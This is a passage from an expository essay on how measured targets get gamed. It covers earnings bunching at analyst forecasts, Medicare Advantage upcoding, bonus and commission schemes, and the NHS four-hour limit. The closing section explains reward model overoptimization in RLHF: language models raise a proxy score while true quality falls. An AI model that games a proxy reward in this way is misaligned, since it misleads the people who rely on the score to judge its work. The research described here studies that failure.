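| The analysts' forecast | 5.63 | Only if the company made a profit and matched the previous year |

They concluded that making a profit mattered most to executives and meeting the forecast least. The ranking comes from the last column rather than from τ, which measures how clearly a break stands out, not how many companies moved. The ranking describes the years up to 1996, and Bissessur and Veenman cite later work showing that the tendency to meet or just beat forecasts grew stronger over time.

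The forecast is the hardest of the three thresholds to test. Analysts try to predict what a company will report, so results would cluster around the forecast even if no company tried to meet it. Degeorge and colleagues therefore compared the two sides of the peak and found that the number of reports fell more steeply just below the forecast than just above it. Large misses were also more common than large beats. The median company met its forecast exactly, but the average result was 5.43 cents below.

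### Ways to find the missing cent

A company's profit depends on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. The company in the example could close its gap by setting aside $100,000 less for bad debts. *Mandatory Disclosure and Management Discretion* analyzes changes in such estimates and finds that those that raised earnings added a median of 2.2 cents a share. For this company, that would be $2.2 million, or 22 times what it needs. Changes that lowered earnings were of similar size, so companies do not revise estimates only to look better.

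Managers can also change what the company does. Degeorge and colleagues list delaying maintenance, postponing training and cutting prices to boost sales. In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury found unusual patterns of this kind among companies with small annual profits. His tests suggested that loss avoidance explained these patterns better than sensible responses to business conditions did. He also found some evidence of the same behaviour around annual forecasts. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed senior financial executives and concluded that the destruction of shareholder value by legal means is pervasive.

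These methods have different costs. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) gives the example of a company that understates its bad debts by $10. This moves $10 of profit into the current year from the next, when the customers fail to pay. Cutting useful advertising by $100 also raises the current year's profit, but the company might lose $110 of sales the next year, which would reduce its total profit over the two years.

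With about 202,000 fewer shares, the company could also reach 49.5 cents a share on the same $49.4 million profit.

Earnings per share also bunch at round figures. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, examined each multiple of ten cents up to a dollar. They found significantly fewer companies than expected just below seven of the ten multiples and significantly more than expected at nine of them, with an especially strong break at $1.00. Taxpayers' round incomes can simply be rough estimates, but earnings per share are calculated by dividing profit by the number of shares, so an excess at round figures suggests that somebody adjusted the profit.

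Executives can also use the same discretion to lower reported earnings. In the model of Degeorge and colleagues, an executive who cannot reasonably reach the threshold does best by reporting even lower earnings, because a poor year is easier to improve on. Lanier (2003) found that managers were more likely to write off assets when they had little room left to avoid narrowly missing a benchmark. Some of the companies missing from just below the threshold may therefore have reported lower earnings rather than higher ones, so the missing mass need not equal the excess mass.

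### A threshold that managers can talk down

A company can influence the forecast that investors judge it by, whereas an English hospital cannot change the four-hour limit and an American school cannot lower its state's proficiency cutoff.

Suppose four analysts forecast 48, 50, 50 and 52 cents for the company in the example, so the consensus is 50. If the finance director persuades the most optimistic analyst to lower their forecast to 48, the consensus falls to 49, and the company's 49.4 cents is enough without any change to its accounts or spending. Degeorge and colleagues retell a story from *Fortune* magazine about a meeting at which Microsoft's Bill Gates and his chief financial officer gave analysts a bleak account of the company's future. Afterwards they congratulated each other on having lowered expectations.

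Analysts have reason to cooperate with managers because they want access to them. Bissessur and Veenman cite evidence that managers reward supportive analysts by letting them ask questions on conference calls. Early in the year, an optimistic forecast helps the company by supporting its share price, but shortly before the results, a slightly low forecast helps by giving it something to beat. Reg FD, a regulation against selective disclosure, did not end private contact between managers and analysts.

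Talking a forecast down counts as gaming here because it makes a company's earnings look better against the forecast without improving its performance. The harm differs from that of false accounts, because investors get a less accurate forecast but the reported profit is still accurate.

When the target is the previous year's earnings, a company can also move it, but only in advance, by reporting less the year before. Zero is fixed, so a break there must come from the earnings themselves or from how researchers handle the data. A break at the forecast can also come from changes to the forecast.

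Analysts may also allow for gaming in their forecasts. Burgstahler and Eames (2003), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Losses and Earnings Decreases*, found that analysts anticipate companies' efforts to avoid small losses and small falls in earnings. If an analyst expects honest earnings of 48 cents and another two cents from generous accounting, she will forecast 50. The company then needs the extra two cents just to meet the forecast, and will miss it by reporting an honest 48.

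### Whether the researchers made the break

Durtschi and Easton argued in articles from 2005 and 2009 that the break at zero came from how researchers had prepared their data. Burgstahler and Chuk summarise the proposed causes as scaling, sample selection and differences between profitable and loss-making companies.

Scaling means dividing earnings by a measure of size, such as the share price. Suppose one company earns two cents a share and another loses two cents, and the first company's shares trade at $10 and the second's at $5. After scaling, the profit is 0.2% of the price and the loss is 0.4%. If this is typical, scaling spreads small losses over twice as wide a range as small profits of the same size. A bin just below zero will then hold half as many companies as one just above, even if no company has managed its earnings. Selection can have a similar effect if companies with small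 losses are less likely to have a recorded share price, because a researcher who needs the price will drop more of them.

Degeorge and colleagues had already noticed a related problem, that dividing by the share price can create a false pile-up at zero. Companies round to the nearest cent, so many report a change of exactly zero. Dividing by the share price spreads out changes of one or two cents but leaves every zero where it was. The researchers avoided this by leaving the figures in cents and dropping the tenth of observations with the highest share prices and the tenth with the lowest.

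Durtschi and Easton's main evidence was that the break disappeared when they stopped scaling earnings. Burgstahler and Chuk replied that the unscaled histograms, which used $100,000 bins for companies of every size, were too crude to detect it. For a very small company, $100,000 is far more than anyone could quietly add to profit, so the bin just below zero is full of companies that could never have reached zero. For a very large company, $100,000 is so little that the gap below zero extends over many bins, and no single bin looks unusual.

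Burgstahler and Chuk divided about 150,000 annual results from 1990 to 2009 into four groups by market value and tried both approaches on unscaled earnings.

| Group by size | Median market value | Break with $100,000 bins | Adjusted bin width | Break with adjusted bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | $7.5 million | Inconclusive | $20,000 | Inconclusive |
| Second | $50.1 million | Yes | $100,000 | Yes |
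| Third | $235.2 million | No | $500,000 | Yes |
| Largest | $1,983 million | No | $2.5 million | Yes |

The evidence for the smallest companies remains inconclusive because their results naturally peak just above zero. The combined histogram shows no break because these companies dominate it. Burgstahler and Chuk found much the same pattern in earnings per share when they used wider bins for companies with higher share prices.

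The break depends on the width of the bins, but Burgstahler and Chuk set every width by the same rule. They kept the bins at roughly the same small percentage of market value, guided by earlier research and by the size of error that auditors usually tolerate. Durtschi and Easton's own width showed a break in the one group where it fitted that rule. This is a convincing answer to the claim that scaling created the break at zero.

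Scaling also cannot explain the breaks at multiples of ten cents. Burgstahler and Chuk cite three studies that found breaks in earnings figures managers had reason to manage, but none in closely related figures they had little reason to manage, even though both were scaled and selected in the same way.

The evidence that earnings bunch at analysts' forecasts is less secure than earlier tests suggested. Other ways of estimating the smooth curve show no detectable break at the forecast in American data from 1976 to 2010, and a rounding effect can explain why the earlier tests found one. Durtschi and Easton also pointed out that analysts' errors tend to be smaller when they forecast too low than when they forecast too high, so earnings that beat the forecast cluster closer to it than earnings that fall short.

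### Small beats without managed accounts

Bissessur and Veenman proposed a reason for this pattern. Suppose an analyst privately expects two companies to each earn 20 cents a share but publishes forecasts of 18 cents to please their managers. The first company is predictable and will earn between 18 and 22 cents. The second could earn anything from 0 to 40 cents.

If every result in those ranges is equally likely, the first company always meets its forecast, and half the time it does so by less than two cents. The second meets its forecast 55% of the time, but by less than two cents only 5% of the time, and it narrowly misses another 5% of the time. Across both companies, narrow beats are 11 times as common as narrow misses, even though both have reported their profits honestly.

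On this account, small beats should be most common when analysts are confident. Bissessur and Veenman tested this on 118,730 quarterly reports from 1993 to 2013, using disagreement among analysts as a measure of uncertainty. Disagreement was about 50% higher before misses of one or two cents than before beats of the same size. The estimated chance of meeting the forecast or beating it by a cent was 14% for a company at the upper quartile of disagreement and 35% for one at the lower quartile.

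Bissessur and Veenman also re-examined a common kind of evidence that earnings management causes small beats: companies that find it harder to manage their earnings report fewer small beats. Most of these relationships disappeared once the researchers accounted for analysts' greater disagreement about such companies.

Predictable earnings help analysts forecast accurately, but they also help managers hit the forecast. A finance director who knows in the last week of the quarter that earnings will be a cent per share short can raise reported earnings by exactly that amount, but one whose estimate could be off by 20 cents wouldn't know how much to add. Bissessur and Veenman report that neither companies' use of earnings management nor their ability to use it explains the study's findings. Researchers cannot observe either directly, so this check is only as reliable as the proxies they use.

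Bissessur and Veenman used a regression that compares narrow beats with narrow misses. One group of companies can have more narrow beats than another simply because all its results are higher relative to the forecasts, even if there is no break in the distribution at the forecast. Byzalov and Basu (2019), in *Modeling the Determinants of Meet-or-Just-Beat Behavior in Distribution Discontinuity Tests*, developed tests for a break that account for several company characteristics. They report that these tests considerably outperform the older kind of regression. If analysts' disagreement were included as a characteristic, such a test could show whether confident forecasts go with a sharper break or only with a higher and narrower distribution.

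Executives' share sales are unlikely to show whether a company narrowly beat its forecast through higher reported earnings or a lower forecast. An executive who plans to sell shares after the results has a motive to arrange a small beat, but he gains just as much from either method.

### What happens to earnings afterwards

Later results are more informative, because some profit should be missing from them if managers brought it forward to produce the small beats. If analysts alone produced the beats, the company's next results should be unaffected.

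Degeorge and colleagues compared how much companies' earnings rose in the year after they had finished close to the previous year's figure. The median rise was 8 cents for companies that had finished zero to four cents above that figure, 9 cents for those five to nine cents above it, and 13 cents for those that had missed it by one to five cents. The article describes all these differences as statistically significant, but its table gives a p-value of 0.44 for the difference between 8 and 9 cents, and the order of those two groups reverses when averages are used instead of medians. Only the comparison with the companies that narrowly missed is solid. Some of those companies may have written off extra costs in the bad year, which would have made the next year's earnings look better.

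They left the forecast out of this test because it moves in response to the company's results and announcements. Gerakos and colleagues have since compared companies that met their fourth-quarter forecast or beat it by a cent with companies that missed by one or two cents. Less of the profit carried over into later periods at the companies that met or just beat the forecast. The difference came from accruals, the part of profit that depends on accounting estimates rather than cash received or paid. They found no sign of cuts in actual spending, which makes sense because managers can do little to change a business in the last few weeks of a quarter.

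They found a different result in annual earnings, using companies whose profits had risen slightly without any growth in sales. The pattern fitted a mixture of about 65% accounting changes and 35% real ones.

Lower forecasts alone would not produce these reversals, so the reversals are good evidence that managers' accounting contributes to small beats. They are not quite proof, because honest estimates also contain errors. A company whose errors happened to add a cent to earnings is more likely to meet the forecast and to lose that cent later, when the errors reverse. The split between accounting and real changes also depends on a model that assumes every accounting adjustment reverses in full in the next period.

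More direct attempts to find managed profit near the threshold have had less success. Researchers often use a regression to predict a company's normal accruals and treat the rest, called discretionary accruals, as a sign that profit was managed. Gerakos and colleagues note that no strong evidence links discretionary accruals to the break at the threshold. They also quote the accounting scholar Ray Ball, who considers the belief that earnings management is "rife" one of the most mistaken in his field. Ball asks how academics could detect with public data what auditors cannot detect with far better information.

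*Living up to Analyst Expectations* (Shore, 2023) uses brokerage mergers instead of a histogram to study how earnings respond to forecasts. When two brokerage firms merge and both have an analyst following the same company, the merged firm often dismisses one of them. If the analyst who leaves was unusually optimistic, the consensus forecast falls for a reason unrelated to the company. Using 27 mergers between 1990 and 2020, Shore found that earnings followed these changes in the forecast roughly one for one, and that the response came entirely through accruals.

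Earnings rose when the forecast rose and fell when it fell. Shore argues that the response would not be so symmetrical if managers were penalised only for missing the forecast. In his model, managers want a high share price, and investors judge the company by both the forecast and the reported earnings. Managers get no special reward for meeting the forecast. If he is right, much of the gaming would occur even if nobody treated the forecast as a pass mark. However, the estimate is very large and comes from few mergers. It also assumes that losing an analyst affects earnings only through the forecast. That may be wrong if the departing analyst was also watching the accounts, although Shore controls for the number of analysts who remain.

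### The break at zero after 2002

After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The Act created a board to oversee auditing, required companies to report on their internal controls, and restricted which other services audit firms could sell to the companies they audited. Three years earlier, Degeorge and colleagues had suggested that an executive might win over an auditor with an unnecessary consulting contract.

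The break at zero in annual earnings then disappeared. According to Burgstahler and Chuk, Gilliam and colleagues documented the disappearance and found no change in scaling and selection, the data artefacts that Durtschi and Easton had blamed for the break. If these artefacts had created the break before 2002, they should have kept creating it afterwards.

It is less certain that the Act was the cause. Every listed company came under it at about the same time, so comparing before and after cannot separate the law's effect from that of the scandals, which had already made investors and auditors more suspicious. Japan passed a similar but milder law in 2006, and the break there shrank but did not vanish, which makes a coincidence less likely.

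Quarterly reports, unlike annual accounts, do not need an audit. In American data up to 2020, the break at zero in quarterly earnings persisted after the Act and shrank by less than the annual one. This fits the idea that closer auditing removed the annual break. However, there are nearly four times as many quarterly results as annual ones, which makes a small remaining break easier to detect. Some estimates show that the break at the previous year's result shrank after the Act, while others show no decline.

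A small profit presumably still looked better than a small loss after 2002. If the Act was responsible for the change, it made it harder for managers to turn a small loss into a small profit. The break at zero thus depended on managers' control over the annual figure as well as on the reward for avoiding a loss.

Companies still narrowly beat forecasts unusually often after the Act, in both annual and quarterly results. One possible reason is that a cent per share is too small for even a stricter auditor to question. Another is that the Act made accounts harder to adjust but did nothing to stop analysts from publishing low forecasts.

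### What small beats can establish

The surviving spike is therefore the harder one to interpret. A steep fall in the number of companies just below the forecast is reasonable evidence that managers or analysts, or both, are helping results meet the forecast. It cannot show which, and it is poor evidence about any single company. The company in the example could have recorded a small beat in any of three ways. It could have reached 50 cents through an honest sale on the last day of the quarter or by trimming its bad-debt estimate, or it could have met a forecast of 49 after a conversation with one analyst.

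Showing that managers adjusted the accounts takes evidence beyond the histogram, such as profits that later reverse through accruals or a company's own admission. Small beats also seem to be a poor guide to which companies manipulate earnings. Bissessur and Veenman cite an analysis of companies that later had to restate their results. In about 55% of the cases where managers appeared to have manipulated earnings, the company had missed the forecast or beaten it by more than a cent. Companies that met the forecast or beat it by a cent did not have unusually high discretionary accruals.

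*One in five firms intentionally misrepresents earnings, say CFOs* (IR Magazine, 2016) reports that 375 chief financial officers estimated that up to a fifth of companies misrepresent their earnings within the accounting rules, by about 10 cents in every dollar. These figures are rough because they are opinions about other companies. For a company reporting earnings of $50 million, 10% would be $5 million, fifty times the $100,000 that separated missing the forecast from beating it.

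## Institutions paid on a continuous scale

All the institutions described so far face a threshold, so they cannot show whether gaming needs one. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the American public health insurance programme for older people, face no threshold. The government pays them more for each further illness they record, with no total at which the payment jumps. These payments, about $615 billion in 2026, are close to the linear reward in the opening model, which led everyone to game a little and left no spike.

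### What one diagnosis is worth

Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service they provide. People who choose Medicare Advantage instead join a private insurer, which receives a fixed sum for each member and pays for that member's care. By 2025, 55% of eligible people had enrolled, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), an annual review by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

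If the sum were the same for everyone, insurers would profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, therefore multiplies a base rate by each member's risk score:

payment = base rate × (sum of coefficients ÷ 1.067) × (1 − 0.059).

Each coefficient represents the extra spending CMS expects from a person's age and sex or from a recorded illness. CMS estimates the coefficients from the records of people in traditional Medicare. Dividing by 1.067 keeps the average score at 1 in 2026, and the 5.9% deduction is meant to allow for private insurers' more thorough recording of illness.

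*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, calculates an insurer's payment for a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His age and sex count for 0.396, diabetes for 0.166, heart failure for 0.360 and the combination of the two for 0.112. (KFF prints 0.336 for heart failure, but its total requires 0.360.) The sum is 1.034, which the formula reduces to 0.912. With a base rate of $12,000, the insurer receives $10,943 a year. If the insurer searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, the sum rises by 0.186 and the payment by nearly $2,000, or 18%.

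The same extra diagnosis would be worth as much to an insurer with healthy members as to one with sick members, whether it was the insurer's first that year or its millionth. Payment still rises in steps, because a diagnosis is either on a person's record or not, and some combinations earn a supplement. MedPAC puts the average value of the 20 most common groups of diagnoses at about $3,400 a year each. For a company with a million members, these steps are so small and numerous that payment rises almost continuously.

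### More illness on record

Insurers have two main ways to add diagnoses beyond those that doctors report when they treat someone. They can give members a questionnaire, called a health risk assessment, and report any condition it reveals, even if nobody treats that condition that year. They can also review medical records, sometimes with AI tools, for illnesses that doctors didn't report. KFF found that these chart reviews raised payments for one in six members.

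Some of the added diagnoses are correct. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors by procedure, so they have little reason to list every illness a patient has. MedPAC calls the difference in recording "coding intensity" and attributes it to fuller documentation, fraud and other causes, which often cannot be told apart using the available data. Coding intensity, like excess mass, therefore does not directly measure gaming.

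Independent records give limited evidence on whether Medicare Advantage members are sicker. A 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues, cited by MedPAC, used laboratory results and medical records and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. Another study found that, in the data that determine payment, obesity was recorded 96% more often among Medicare Advantage members, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. If both studies are right, the extra diagnoses do not mean that these members are sicker. The diagnoses could still be accurate, because doctors in traditional Medicare may have left the same illnesses unrecorded.

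Even honest recording would lead to overpayment under this formula. When doctors in traditional Medicare leave an illness off the record, the cost of treating it raises the coefficients for the patient's other characteristics. An insurer that records every illness then collects both the inflated payments for those characteristics and a separate payment for the illness itself.

Diabetes provides stronger evidence that money affects the choice of label. The formula used to pay more for diabetes with complications than without. MedPAC found that private insurers reported uncomplicated diabetes less often than traditional Medicare did, and complicated diabetes far more often. The insurers that recorded the most illness overall reported diabetes with acute complications twice as often as traditional Medicare did for similar people. Part of this difference could arise because insurers search more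 carefully for complications. CMS has since given all three grades of diabetes the same coefficient, so insurers no longer gain by moving a patient from one grade to another, though they still gain by recording diabetes.

### The same people under two payment systems

Researchers could not detect any of this from a histogram of risk scores. If insurers raised every score by 10%, the distribution would stretch to the right without bunching anywhere, and it would look the same as that of a population that was 10% sicker. Comparing the two programmes' average scores would not distinguish inflated scores from sicker members either, because people choose which programme to join, and healthy people may choose differently from sick people.

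Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by looking at the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever programme they belonged to. Suppose the average is 1.00, and the share of people with private insurers rises from 20% to 30%. If both programmes recorded illness in the same way, the average would stay at 1.00 no matter who switched, because moving people between two groups does not change their combined average. If private insurers recorded scores 10% higher for the same people, and those who switched were of average health, the average would rise to 1.01. The rise in the average as private enrolment grows therefore isolates the difference in recording.

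Geruso and Layton used differences in how fast enrolment grew across counties to estimate that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. According to MedPAC's account of the county results, scores rose about 6% faster in the first year after joining and about 2% faster in the second. Geruso and Layton also followed people in Massachusetts from the insurance they held before 65 into either a private plan or traditional Medicare, to compare each person's later score with an earlier one. Coding was more intense where the insurer and the doctors belonged to the same business. This makes sense because doctors record the diagnoses but the insurer receives the payment, so an insurer that does not employ the doctors has to persuade them to record more.

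The county method assumes that a county's population did not become sicker for some other reason just as private enrolment grew. Studies using other methods, with different weaknesses, support the same conclusion. MedPAC cites one study that used prescriptions to control for health and found that risk scores grew about 1% a year faster in private plans between 2008 and 2015. Another followed people who switched out of traditional Medicare and estimated coding intensity at 18.6% in 2021.

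### The latest official estimate

MedPAC estimates that scores in Medicare Advantage were about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and projects a gap of about 10% for 2026. The gap has narrowed mainly because, between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in a new version of the formula that dropped or limited diagnoses private insurers recorded unusually often. After the 5.9% deduction, the 2026 gap is still about 4% (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04), which costs Medicare $22 billion.

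The commission compares people of the same age, sex, institutional residence and eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes), and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. In a conference summary of this analysis, MedPAC (2026) acknowledges that some of the difference could reflect worse health among private insurers' members. Adding more characteristics to the comparison barely changed the overall estimate. Insurers dispute MedPAC's figures, but Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) calls them highly credible.

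CMS staff estimated a smaller figure, between 1.5% and 2.0% after the deduction. KFF explains that they applied the new formula to diagnoses from 2022. Coding intensity tends to grow every year, so 2% in 2022 is compatible with 4% in 2026. CMS expects the coding trend to raise scores by another 2.5% in 2027, according to TechTarget's *Insurers get a 2.48% MA pay bump after close call with a flat rate*. Starting that year, CMS will ignore most diagnoses from chart reviews that aren't linked to a medical visit.

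The flat deduction recovers money but barely reduces the incentive to game. In KFF's example, it lowers the value of the obesity diagnosis from $2,092 to $1,968, leaving 94% of the reward. In the opening model, a 5.9% cut in a linear reward would reduce gaming by only 5.9%. The deduction is also the same for every insurer, although their coding differs greatly. MedPAC found that 16% of members in 2024 belonged to plans whose coding intensity was below the deduction, so those plans lost money for recording illness much as traditional Medicare does. Eight companies had coding intensity more than 20% above traditional Medicare, and they can spend the extra revenue on dental care or lower charges, which attracts members away from competitors that code less intensively.

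### Spikes are easy to find

Gaming is easier to detect at a threshold than under a linear reward. With a threshold, researchers know where to look, and the results on either side provide much of the comparison. The four-hour spike, for example, can be found in an afternoon using the waiting times from one English hospital. With a linear reward, researchers need an outside comparison, such as the same people under another rule or a record that nobody had reason to alter. Medicare provides one because its two programmes operate side by side, but the evidence on Medicare Advantage still required years of records and several research designs, and the size of the effect remains in dispute. Many other continuous rewards apply to everyone from the same date, so researchers have no comparison group.

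This difference affects which cases become known. Suppose there are 100 institutions with step rewards and 100 with linear ones, and half of each group game their measure to the same extent. If researchers detect and publish 80% of the cases at thresholds and 20% of the cases on slopes, 40 of the 50 known cases will involve a threshold, even though both groups gamed equally.

The detection rates are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones without knowing how much gaming went unnoticed. But the direction of the bias is hard to doubt, because bunching methods miss gaming that doesn't cluster at a threshold. The hospital, school and company cases are good evidence that people respond to thresholds, but the number of such cases tells us little about whether people respond less to other incentives.

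### Bonuses with a floor and a cap

Pay plans that combine a continuous scale with thresholds or changes in rate allow a closer test, since the same employee faces different rewards at different levels of performance. Healy (1985), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, studied the annual bonuses of executives at 94 large American companies. Typically, the company paid no bonus until profit reached a floor, then paid a share of each further dollar. Some plans also had a cap, beyond which further profit did not raise the bonus.

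Suppose executives share a bonus of 5% of profit between a floor of $100 million and a cap of $150 million. If profit before any manipulation is $120 million, reporting another $1 million adds $50,000 to the bonus. If it is $170 million, the last $20 million earns them nothing this year, but could earn them $1 million if they defer it to a year when profit is below the cap. If it is $80 million and they cannot reach the floor, they lose no bonus by recording $20 million of next year's costs early, which lowers this year's reported profit to $60 million and raises next year's.

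Healy found this pattern in companies' accruals. Executives tended to choose accruals that lowered profit when it was below the floor or above the cap, and were more likely to choose ones that raised it when it was between the two. The direction of the gaming therefore depended on whether a little more profit would raise the bonus, and when it would not, the gaming tended to make the company look worse.

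The result at the cap has held up better than the result at the floor. Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995), in *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings*, had confidential data on actual bonuses, whereas Healy had to infer from published accounts where each company stood relative to the cap and floor. They also found that executives held profit down once the bonus had reached its maximum, but they found no such evidence below the floor and concluded that Healy's method had probably produced his result there. One difficulty with the floor result is that low accruals reduce profit, so companies with low accruals are more likely to fall below the floor whatever their executives intend.

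### Sales at the end of the year and the quarter

When a bonus depends on the year's total, the last day of the year becomes a threshold too. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, separated this effect from seasonal changes in demand by comparing American manufacturers whose accounting years end in different months. Oyer found that sales were higher at the end of a company's own accounting year, and lower at the start of the next, than the season would explain.

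We would expect this pattern if salespeople and executives hurried deals through to reach a quota, or put them off once they had reached it. But Oyer observed the companies' sales, not their employees' contracts. Pressure from investors to report a good year could produce some of the same pattern without any bonus.

Larkin (2014) closed much of that gap in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, using a large software company's records and commission plan. The commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more within a quarter, then reset to its lowest level at the start of the next. Pay therefore rose faster as sales increased, but didn't jump at any threshold.

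Suppose a simplified plan pays a salesperson 2% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10% on everything above that, and two customers each intend to buy $1 million of software. If they sign in different quarters, the salesperson earns $20,000 on each sale, or $40,000 in total. If both sign in the same quarter, the salesperson earns $20,000 on the first sale and $100,000 on the second. The salesperson can therefore offer the second customer a 20% discount to sign early and still earn $100,000 in total. The company gives up $200,000 of revenue and pays $60,000 more in commission for sales it would have made anyway.

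Larkin found that salespeople timed deals to suit their pay plan and agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them well. This mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue. He tested whether the company was simply charging different customers different prices and found that this did not explain the discounts. The revenue figure leaves out any benefits of the plan, which may also have made salespeople work harder or attracted better ones.

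### Jensen's case for a straight line

Jensen (2003), a financial economist, argued in *Paying People to Lie* that companies cause such behaviour by tying pay to budget targets. Managers who will earn a bonus for reaching a target have a reason to understate what they can achieve while the company is setting it, and later to move sales and costs between periods to reach it. Each lie also deprives the company of information it needs for planning. He proposed paying people the same amount for each unit of performance regardless of the budget target, with no floor, cap or jump.

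In the software example, a flat 6% commission would pay $120,000 on two $1 million deals whether the customers signed in the same quarter or a year apart. The salesperson would gain nothing by hurrying the second customer, and offering that customer a 20% discount would cost him $12,000 in commission. Executives whose bonuses rose in a straight line with profit would likewise have no reason to move profit between years, except to get the money sooner, and they would have no target to negotiate down.

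A straight line removes the motive to move results around, because moving them leaves the total unchanged, but it keeps the motive to add to the total. An insurer in Medicare Advantage gains little from shifting a diagnosis from one member to another, but it gains from every diagnosis it adds, whatever its average score. A flat commission gives every salesperson a reason to invent sales all year, including those far above or below quota, who would have no reason to do so under a step reward. Jensen's proposal therefore suits measures that are hard to inflate and easy to shift, such as signed and paid orders. When a measure depends on the judgement of the people it rewards, such as how many illnesses a patient has, a straight line may spread the gaming to people who previously had no reason for it.

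The line is also hard to keep straight in practice. Few employees would accept a contract that required them to pay money back after a very bad year, but a floor at zero puts a bend in the line. If the company sets next year's line according to this year's result, employees again have a reason to hold results down.

### An average wait instead of a limit

The National Health Service came close to trying such a change in English emergency departments. In March 2019, a review led by Stephen Powis, NHS England's medical director, proposed replacing the four-hour limit with measures of the average time patients spent in the department, how quickly staff assessed new arrivals, and how quickly they treated the most critically ill.

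An average gives every minute the same weight. If a department sees 300 patients a day, getting one of them out ten minutes sooner lowers the average by two seconds, whether that patient leaves after 3 hours 55 minutes instead of 4 hours 5 or after 50 minutes instead of an hour. Staff would have no special reason to act in the fourth hour, so the spike should disappear. Unlike under the limit, they would also have a reason to keep hurrying a patient who had already waited five hours.

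But the average would not protect individual patients as the limit does, including those whose illness staff have not yet recognised. If 60 people with minor injuries each leave five minutes early, the time saved offsets one patient's staying five hours longer. Hospitals would also still have a reason to make placeholder admissions, and they would have it throughout a visit instead of mainly just before four hours. Admitting a patient instead of observing him for two more hours takes two hours off the department's total whenever it happens. And if NHS England had penalised hospitals whose average exceeded a set maximum, that maximum would have been a new threshold, with hospitals instead of patients bunching at it.

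From May 2019, 14 hospital trusts tested the new measures and stopped reporting their four-hour results. The trial could have shown directly how much of the spike depended on the limit, but there is little evidence on this. The monthly four-hour percentage would not have revealed a spike even if these trusts had kept publishing it. NHS England did not choose the trusts at random, and less than a year later the pandemic changed the number of patients and the way departments worked. Staff who had worked to the four-hour limit for 15 years and knew it might return may also have kept many of their old habits, so a spike that lasted through the first months of the trial would not have shown that the limit had no effect.

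NHS England consulted on a wider set of replacement measures in December 2020, but the limit was never abolished. In January 2023, the government and NHS England made it the basis of their recovery plan for emergency care. The 14 trusts went back to reporting four-hour results that May.

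## Training on a continuous score: the overoptimization curve

Developers often train language models on a continuous reward. A second model scores each answer, and training rewards every small rise in the score, much as Medicare Advantage rewards an insurer for every extra diagnosis. Unlike with an insurer, researchers can increase the pressure on a language model in stages and check both the score and a better measure of what they want at each stage. In many such experiments the better measure rises at first and then falls, while the score keeps rising.

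### From human choices to a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts with a language model that has already learned from examples to follow instructions. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person chooses the better one. Once developers have many thousands of these choices, they train a reward model, which is a language model altered to produce a single number r for each answer. Training adjusts the numbers until they predict people's choices as well as possible through the formula

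P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, it predicts 88%.

The reward model can score answers that no person has read, so developers can use it millions of times at little cost. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged language model writes n answers to each question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

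Both methods shift the distribution of answers away from where it started. KL divergence measures the size of the shift:

KL = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the original probability of answer x and P(x) is the new one. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.4 for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reward, to keep the model close to its starting point.

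### A stand-in for human judgement

A reward model learns from a limited number of choices, so its score is only a proxy for human judgement. To find where the two diverge, researchers would need people to judge answers at every stage of training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and called its score the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each of these proxies and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

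One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" By a small proxy's scores, the best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The pothole's gold score was higher than the sponge's, so even the gold reward is an imperfect guide to what a sensible reader would choose. Scores for single questions vary erratically, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

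### Two formulas for the curve

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the average gold reward R for each method, using d for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain over the untrained model. In the first formula, α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β determines how fast that gain shrinks.

As an illustration, let α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula, values chosen for easy arithmetic. The gold reward is 0.9 when d = 1 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where the answers are no better than before any optimization. The slope of the curve is 1 − 0.2d, so returns diminish from the start. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion samples per question, whereas the 60,000 in the experiment reached about d = 3.2.

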